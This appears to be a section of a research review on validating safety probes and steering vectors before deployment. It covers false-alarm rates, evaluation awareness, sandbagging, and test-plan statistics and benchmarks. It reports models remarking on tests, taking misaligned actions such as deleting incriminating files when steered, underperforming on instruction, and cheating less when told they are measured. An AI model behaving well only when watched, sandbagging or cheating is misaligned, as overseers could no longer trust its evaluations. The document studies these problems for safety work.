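### False alarms when attacks are rare

A monitor does not change the model's activations, so its off-target effect is the false alarm, which may block or delay a legitimate request. The share of alarms that are false depends on the probe's error rates and on how common attacks are. The next table applies the selected probe's error rates on short inputs (0.7% of ordinary requests flagged and 8.58% of attacks missed) to a million requests, using hypothetical attack rates.

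| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,142 | 858 | 6,930 | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 914 | 86 | 6,993 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 9 | 6,999 | 1.3% |

If one request in 10,000 is an attack, about 77 of every 78 requests the probe flags are false alarms, even though it classifies more than 99% of all requests correctly. Blocking every flagged request would therefore mostly affect innocent users.

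A second check can remove most false alarms. If Flash examined all 7,090 alarms in the last row and made its errors independently of the probe, about 84 attacks and 21 false alarms would remain. The real result would probably be worse, because a language model is more likely to flag a harmless request if the probe also flagged it.

The probe also flagged short, legitimate cybersecurity questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary requests, so its false alarms would disproportionately affect people who defend computer systems. Companies deliberately accept some false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. Its summary does not specify whether those classifiers are probes, but the trade-off between blocking jailbreaks and avoiding false alarms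 is the same either way.

### Harmful requests and harmful answers

Google uses its probes to classify requests. Their scores are not forecasts of what the model will do, since a model can recognize a harmful request and refuse it. In *Latent Safety Probes* (November 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues tested how much detecting a harmful request differs from predicting the model's response. They used four families of open models and a checklist of eleven tests, which they call gates, although these do not switch on any steering.

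Eight of the tests concern prediction. They check, for example, whether the probe relies on a shortcut such as answer length, whether it works on data from another source, and whether it does better than chance on shuffled labels. Two concern causal claims. One requires three methods of measuring causal effects to produce similar rankings, and the other requires the model to keep its abilities when researchers remove the probe's direction. The last test measures how well the probe withstands deliberate changes to the activations and has no pass mark.

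In the main comparison, Li and colleagues scored probes and safety judges (language models trained to recognize unsafe text) on the same cases. The gaps between their scores were calculated before rounding.

| What they predicted | AUROC of probes | AUROC of best judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the request is harmful | 0.98 | 0.965 | +0.018 |
| Whether the model's answer is unsafe | 0.83 | 0.842 | −0.010 |

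The probes were excellent at recognizing harmful requests but much worse at predicting unsafe answers, where their small advantage over the judges disappeared. Both gaps between probes and judges are exploratory because the researchers chose the best of each after seeing the scores. The choice of comparison also matters. The probes appeared to lead by 0.385 against a simple program that searched answers for 16 refusal patterns. In another scenario, answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, so a high score there would be weak evidence about the activations.

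Five of the eight prediction tests passed within the conditions tested, and the other three were only partly complete. The three causal methods were required to agree, but they disagreed in all four model families. Deliberately changing the activations reversed the probes' rankings in all ten configurations tested, though this requires access to the model's internals.

Despite these results, activations can contain information about the coming answer. In a follow-up study, Li and colleagues trained new probes directly on whether answers were safe and tested them on requests held out of training. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The AUROC was 0.983 on Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 on the other three models. On Llama it was still 0.973 when the comparison included only harmful requests, so the probe was not just recognizing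 the type of request. In one example, the model refused a user's request for a graphic depiction of violence. The probe for harmful requests gave the case 0.998, and the probe for unsafe answers gave it 0.069.

A company that wants to forecast its model's behaviour should therefore train and test a probe on behaviour. Language models produced the labels in this study, so even a probe trained this way may partly predict their labelling mistakes.

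### Suppressing signs of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is a problem for safety testing because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, released with the model in 2025, describes an attempt to measure this with steering. The tests included 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in any of them, but it remarked on being in a test in more than 80%.

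Anthropic selected 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness:

- four SAE features that had become more active on misalignment tests during training, such as one for fake or suspicious content;
- six more SAE features found by ad hoc methods, such as one for living in a simulation or dream;
- four differences between the activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real".

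The researchers then steered against each of the 14 directions at every token. In all 14 cases, this reduced remarks about being in a test. In some, it also increased misaligned actions, by an amount that depended on the type of test.

| Test | Remarks on being in a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered (highest) | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
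| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The 8–9% is the highest result among the 14 directions, and most of the others gave 0–5%. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the selected ones. These reduced the remarks less and caused no misaligned actions, so steering strongly in an arbitrary direction is not enough to produce the effect. But the four directions built from prompts had different lengths, so the control does not match them exactly.

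It is harder to tell whether the directions represent evaluation awareness or something related to it. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might also include part of what makes the model behave ethically, but considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour. General wariness seems a more plausible confound. A model steered away from "fake or suspicious content" might also become less suspicious of bad instructions, whether or not it thinks about tests. This would fit the results from longer simulated conversations, where the extra misbehaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions. A test like Xu and Sun's, with a wariness vector as the competing target, would help to separate wariness from evaluation awareness.

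No user receives the steered answers, but side effects still matter because steering that damages the model's reasoning might itself cause misaligned actions, which the researchers would then attribute to lower awareness. Anthropic tuned the steering strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without serious damage, and excluded garbled transcripts. In one example, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without the reasoning that usually accompanies such an act, and Anthropic accepts that steering may have impaired its thinking. Anthropic did not measure the model's general abilities under steering in these experiments.

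The evidence that these features affect unsteered behaviour is weaker. Anthropic used 1,000 transcripts from an earlier version of the model to check whether the four features that had grown during training could predict misaligned actions when the model did not mention a test. They could, but only slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness may therefore explain some of the model's good behaviour, but these features account for only a small part of the variation between transcripts.

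### Strong decoding and weak steering in an open model

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used six datasets to train probes at each of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers to distinguish tests from real use. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829, but they used another, with an AUROC of 0.816, in later experiments because it worked on more kinds of prompt. For comparison, random directions scored 0.517 and prompt length scored 0.584. The researchers chose the best layers on the same data they used to report the probes' scores, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

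They then tried to use the directions against sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Llama answered 58.6% of 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when a prompt told it to underperform. The researchers measured how much of this 43-point loss each intervention recovered:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy this implies |
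|---|---|---|
| Probe directions | under 5% | under 18% |
| Best SAE feature | 25% | about 26% |
| Unrelated SAE feature, for Japanese emoticons | about 22% | about 25% |
| Telling the model in the prompt that it is deployed | 83% | about 51% |

Steering with the probe directions had almost no effect. The result of steering with SAE features is hard to interpret because a feature for emoticons worked nearly as well as the most effective relevant feature. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE features may have added noise rather than changed what the model believed about its situation.

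The failure of the probe directions is also less informative than it looks. Llama underperformed because it was instructed to, so it didn't need to work out whether it was in a test. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model did not use its representation of testing for this task. The steering may also have been too weak. They rescaled the probe directions to length 1 and tried strengths of only 0.5 and 1.0 in either direction. If they added these vectors without further scaling, the vectors were probably tiny compared with the residual stream. They report no positive control, such as a check that steering changed the model's answer when it was asked whether it was in a test.

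In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared detection and steering for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. The best layer for steering was sometimes well before the best layer for detection. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave better detectors and the difference of means gave better steering vectors, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy.

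Anthropic's result is consistent with this one. The prompt in the sandbagging experiment had already determined the behaviour, whereas Claude chose how to behave in the honeypots, so a belief that it was being tested could affect its choice.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic has repeated suppression experiments on some later models, and evaluation awareness has remained a concern. The limitations listed in its August 2026 *Risk Report* include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator with interpretability tools had reviewed transcripts from the company's behavioural audit, and a judge had scored each transcript from 1 to 10. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared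 with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

A score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that internal readings link awareness of a test to a specific choice. Testing that causal claim would require suppressing the awareness and checking whether the choice changes. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

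Changing the prompt is one way to estimate the effect without using the model's internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the result of adding a line to a honeypot prompt to say that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single scenario, but it is direct evidence that telling the newer model about a test can change what it does. The added line could also serve as a positive control for steering. If a direction represents awareness of a test, suppressing it should bring back some of the cheating when the line is present.

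Anthropic also briefly planned to use steering on live requests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, which announced hidden safeguards to limit the model's help with developing frontier AI models. The safeguards would use prompt changes, steering vectors or other methods to make answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Willison, 2026). The company reversed the policy within 48 hours after strong criticism, and users now see when a safeguard transfers them to another model. The 0.03% estimate covers only how often the safeguards would apply. Judging them would also have required knowing how many of the affected requests were legitimate and whether steering made the answers worse in unintended ways, such as by adding errors that users could not recognize.

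For Google's probes, decoding passes on most test sets but is weak on multi-turn and rewritten attacks. The off-target check, a count of false alarms, is documented for test data but not for live use. Localization and steering were not tested. In Li and colleagues' audit, decoding passes for harmful requests and, with separately trained probes, for unsafe answers, but the causal methods fail the test of agreement with each other. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, decoding is weak and localization was not tested. Steering passes on honeypots for some directions but has no effect on misaligned actions in the financial-crimes test, and the off-target check is incomplete. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, decoding passes, but steering with the probes fails at the strengths tried. Localization and off-target effects were not tested.

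## What validation fit for deployment would require

An intervention that changes the answers real users receive needs more evidence than steering used only in safety tests or a probe that only raises alarms. The four stages provide much of that evidence, but a company also has to decide how many test cases are enough and what to do after release.

### A test plan

Suppose a company wants to add a steering vector to its assistant to make the assistant refuse fewer harmless requests. The table lists the steps of a possible plan, each with a problem from an earlier case that the step guards against.

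| Step | What the company does | Earlier problem |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and use | Writes, for example, "refusals of harmless English chat requests fall by at least 10 percentage points" | A vector meant to detect contradictions favoured the word "contradiction" |
| Freeze the intervention | Fixes one model version, layer, vector, strength, sampling method and, if there is a gate, threshold | The triage study sampled tokens differently with and without steering |
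| Use held-out and shifted data | Tests new requests, then other languages, long conversations and jailbreaks | Xun's gate never fired in the worlds that needed it |
| Score full answers | Generates complete replies, and has people check some of them | A judge counted garbled text as harmful answers |
| Run matched controls | Compares no steering, equally disruptive random directions and a rival vector | Kantian and utilitarian vectors had the same effect |
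| Test rivals | Tries a prompt instruction and fine-tuning, compared at equal effect | Fine-tuning reduced a supervisor's workload more than gated steering did |
| Check a harm panel | Chooses the behaviours and the acceptable losses before scoring | Jailbreaks worked more often after steering |
| Run a limited trial | Steers answers for a small, random share of users | Zavattari and colleagues tested their gate only in an artificial workspace |
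| Monitor, with a way to switch off | Reviews live answers and sets a stopping rule in advance | Google's published error rates don't cover live use |
| Retest after updates | Repeats the tests on each new model version | A line about being measured changed Claude Fable 5.2's behaviour far more than Fable 5.1's |

Decoding and localization mainly help the company choose what to freeze. It should make that choice using one set of requests, write down the pass marks, and only then score the intervention on a separate test set. If it changes the intervention's layer or strength after seeing the scores, it needs new test data.

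Before the trial, the company can test the steered model on copies of real requests without showing anyone the answers. This poses no risk to users, but it can't show how people would respond. In the trial, a randomly assigned comparison group matters because the mix of requests may change from week to week for reasons unrelated to steering.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the steered model causes no serious harm in n independent test cases. If the true rate of harm were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

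(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Clean cases | Harm rate they still allow |
|---|---|
| 65 | about 4.6% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

In the triage study, Qwen had detected only 65 hazards before steering, so even an intervention that broke none of those detections could have had a true breakage rate as high as 4.6%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no breakage, and at 100,000 conversations a day, a 0.1% rate still allows 100 harmful ones. If one test case is harmful, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases tested, so the company would need about 4,700 cases to reach 0.1%.

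The test cases also have to resemble the requests the model will get in deployment. Three thousand rewordings of 50 requests contain much less information than 3,000 separate requests. The bound doesn't apply to attackers, because they search for inputs that work instead of drawing them at random.

Measuring a loss of general ability requires a different calculation because the unsteered model also makes mistakes. If both versions answer the same n questions and steering changes whether the answer is correct on a share d of them, the margin of error on the change in accuracy (one-sided, 95%) is roughly 1.645 × √(d/n). With d = 0.1, the margin is 15 percentage points for 12 questions, the size of Zavattari and colleagues' ability test, and 2.3 points for 500. A margin of 1 point requires about 2,700 questions.

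A larger harm panel produces more false alarms. If steering harmed none of the 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues measured, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about three of them (67 × 0.05 = 3.35). Retesting the flagged behaviours on fresh prompts at the same level would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.17.

A test may find no significant harm only because it was too small. For the harms that matter most, the company should therefore require evidence that each loss is below its margin. If steering pushes even one behaviour past its margin, it then has at most a 5% chance of passing the whole panel. But a large panel would also reject harmless interventions. If a harmless one had a 90% chance of passing each of 67 independent tests, it would pass all of them less than 0.1% of the time. With ten tests and a 99% chance on each, it would pass all of them about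 90% of the time. A sensible compromise is a short list of behaviours where a failure can block release and a longer list where a failure only prompts further tests.

The rule for switching off steering in live use needs similar arithmetic. Suppose the unsteered assistant gives a harmful answer in 1 of 1,000 conversations, and reviewers check 3,000 steered conversations a week. If steering makes no difference, they will find three harmful answers a week on average, and eight or more in only about 1% of weeks, so a rule that switches steering off at eight would rarely trigger by mistake. If steering tripled the rate, the rule would trigger in about 68% of weeks.

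### FaithSteer-BENCH

Researchers have already proposed parts of such a plan. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose a steering strength once, on calibration data, and keep it for every later test. A method must then meet three thresholds, which they call gates, though these don't control when steering is applied.

- **Effect:** The average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 percentage points, and the gain must not vary much between questions.
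- **Ability:** Accuracy on general tests may fall by at most 2 points.
- **Robustness:** When the researchers alter the prompt, the steered probability of the target answer must stay at or above 80% of its original value, even in the worst case.

The alterations include giving the model a role, adding a rule that may conflict with the steering, relabelling options A and B as 1 and 2, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The benchmark tests eight behaviours, all with multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for refusal, where Ding and colleagues applied all three marks to two kinds of vector.

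| Model | Vector | Target answer: unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Share kept in worst case | Marks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Difference of means | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | Ability |
| Llama-2-7B | Probe | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | None |
| Llama-2-13B | Difference of means | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% | Ability |
| Llama-2-13B | Probe | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 65% | None |
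| Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% | Ability |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 75% | None |
| Gemma-7B | Difference of means | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | Ability, robustness |
| Gemma-7B | Probe | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 72% | None |

No combination passed the threshold for effect, in some cases because the thresholds were strict. In Gemma, for example, the probe direction raised accuracy on the target answer from 32% to 74%, but the average probability reached only 0.64. None of the 128 combinations of behaviour, model and method in the full results for ordinary prompts appears to meet every condition for effect.

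The one pass for robustness is misleading. With Base64, all eight probabilities were close to 0.5, as they would be if the models were guessing between two options. These models may have been unable to read the questions. A drop from 0.58 to 0.5 keeps 86% of the original value, while a drop from 0.77 to 0.5 keeps only 65%, so vectors that had little effect to begin with are more likely to reach the mark. A better measure would be how much of the gain from steering remains when steered and unsteered answers are compared under each alteration.

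The data also need checking. For Llama-2-7B, all 15 hallucination figures are identical to the corrigibility figures, which suggests a copying error. Most accuracies are multiples of 0.02, which is consistent with about 50 questions per behaviour. At that sample size, a 5-point rise would represent a net change of fewer than three questions.

The benchmark's main advantage is that it uses a fixed steering strength, since a company can't retune steering for every prompt. It does not test full answers or compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It checks only whether steering harms general abilities, so it would probably have missed the drop in jailbreak resistance in the over-refusal study.

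### TRUST and the actionability checklist

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a framework called TRUST, which grades methods for explaining models on five tiers:

1. The model is accurate, and the explanation is faithful to its workings and useful for the task.
2. Independent experts review the explanations, ideally without knowing which are real and which are controls.
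3. The explanations are stable under small changes and mean the same thing to different readers.
4. The method works on many datasets, preferably dozens.
5. Someone acts on an explanation, and a new experiment or field trial confirms the result.

The fifth tier, prospective validation, tests predictions after they are made. One method based on decision trees suggested five genetic effects on a heart disease, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of them. CD-T and SPEX, two methods for explaining language models, have not undergone this kind of validation. In Sanchez and Yu's example, CD-T identified words behind a model's cancer scores, and urologists found them relevant, but nobody used the explanations to improve the scoring or make it safer.

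These grades are the researchers' own judgments, and Yu helped develop all four methods they assess. For one method, they also count agreement with published experiments towards the fifth tier, which is weaker evidence than a new trial. TRUST contributes the idea that real-world success needs its own test, but it grades explanations and sets no rules for steering strength or side effects.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist for researchers who want their findings to be useful. The steps are to define a goal, identify who will use the result, propose a concrete action, carry it out, and test it on large models with realistic data. The last item is a set of success criteria. The method should beat prompting and fine-tuning, generalize, leave other abilities intact, and give explanations that their audience can use.

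The most valuable part of the checklist is the comparison with prompting and fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues object that interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods. But the checklist has no numerical pass marks or sample sizes, so two teams could follow it and require very different amounts of evidence.

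| Part of the test plan | FaithSteer-BENCH | TRUST | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Fixed set of behaviours | Yes | Yes |
| One frozen strength | Yes | No | No |
| Shifted data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompting and fine-tuning as rivals | No | No | Yes |
| Harm to other behaviours | General abilities only | No | Unrelated abilities |
| Real-world trial | No | Yes | Not required |
| Stopping rule and retesting | No | No | No |

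### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, but an amendment adopted this year postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the Annex III duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight remain unchanged.

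The technical standards are also late. A company that follows the EU's harmonized standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Orgad and colleagues say the Act requires explainability for high-risk systems and cite its right to an explanation of individual decisions. Explaining a decision to the person it affects is a different task from showing that a steering vector changes only its target.

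The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still deciding how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. A discussion paper creates no duties, so a company building a triage assistant can't yet treat it as a list of required tests.

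These duties and proposals mostly apply to the whole system, so a company could presumably satisfy many of them with a steering vector that nobody understands, as long as the system worked and people could oversee it.

### Why not test only the whole system?

If a steered model passes realistic tests and outperforms strong alternatives, it may seem pointless to ask whether the vector is decodable or where the behaviour originates. Requiring vectors to be decodable with the logit lens would have ruled out ten working function vectors in Nadaf's study.

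Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind takes a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success on them is evidence of progress towards the real goal. Much of its work in 2024 went into SAEs. It measured progress there by reconstruction error and sparsity, and felt it had learned little from improving those measures.

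The researchers learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected a probe built from a few interpretable SAE features to generalize better to new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, and developing new ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives Anthropic's steering against evaluation awareness as a model for such work, because subtracting a simple difference in activations was useful where more ambitious reverse-engineering had not been.

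Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task carries over only if the task rules out other explanations for that success. Two probes could score equally well on a test even though one detects the intended property and the other detects something correlated with it. The probes would then behave differently on inputs where that correlation did not hold. Joshi and colleagues think the SAE probes failed because the training data had not determined which features should generalize. They argue that knowing why a method works lets a company identify which assumption to check and what failure to expect if the assumption is false.

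That is a good argument for investigating mechanisms, but it doesn't show that explaining a mechanism can replace the end-to-end test. A researcher's account of it may be wrong or incomplete. Causal tracing gave a plausible account of where models store facts, yet it hardly predicted where edits would work. The SAE probes failed despite being more interpretable.

Whether an intervention is good enough to release should depend on end-to-end tests. Evidence about the mechanism is more useful for choosing those tests and making them harder. For example, anyone who noticed that the examples behind Yuan and Vlachos's vector also differed in their labels would have good reason to test it on entailments, but the drop in accuracy there was still a behavioural result.

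End-to-end testing also has limits. Ruling out a harm that occurs once in a million cases would take about three million tests without a failure, and random sampling does not cover an attacker's most effective inputs. Testers can use evidence about the mechanism to focus a limited number of tests on the inputs most likely to cause failures.

Nanda's example of evaluation awareness is another exception. The post treats the misaligned actions that appeared under steering as evidence of misalignment hidden by the model's awareness, but steering could also have caused them by impairing the model's judgment or making it less wary. Nobody knows the true rate of misaligned actions that the steered model should match, so the measurement can't be tested end to end. To interpret the result, researchers need evidence about what the steering direction represents and what else it changes.

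### Which uses need which stages

Joshi and colleagues also suggest that how precisely researchers must separate concepts depends on the use. A yes-or-no classifier can work even if its inputs mix several concepts, as long as a straight boundary separates the two classes. Steering requires separating a group of related concepts from the rest, and editing knowledge requires separating individual items. Joshi and colleagues leave open how much separation is enough in practice.

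The table applies the same approach to the four stages. "Useful" means that the evidence can help improve the intervention or its tests but should not be the basis for deciding whether to use the intervention.

| Use | Decoding | Localization | Steering or editing | Off-target check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that alerts a person | Required on realistic inputs | Not needed | Not needed | Count of false alarms |
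| Steering or editing without a gate | Useful | Useful | Required | Required |
| Steering with a gate | Required for the gate | Useful | Required | Required with the gate running |
| Removing knowledge | Useful for finding remnants | Useful | Required, including after further training | Required |
| Steering in a safety test | Required | Useful | Required, with rival vectors | Required |
| Explaining how a model works | Required | Required | Useful | Needed only for claims of specificity |

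Validating knowledge removal also requires testing whether retraining brings back the supposedly forgotten facts, as it did in Guo and colleagues' study. A company could run this test without knowing where the facts are stored, so localization is useful here but not required.
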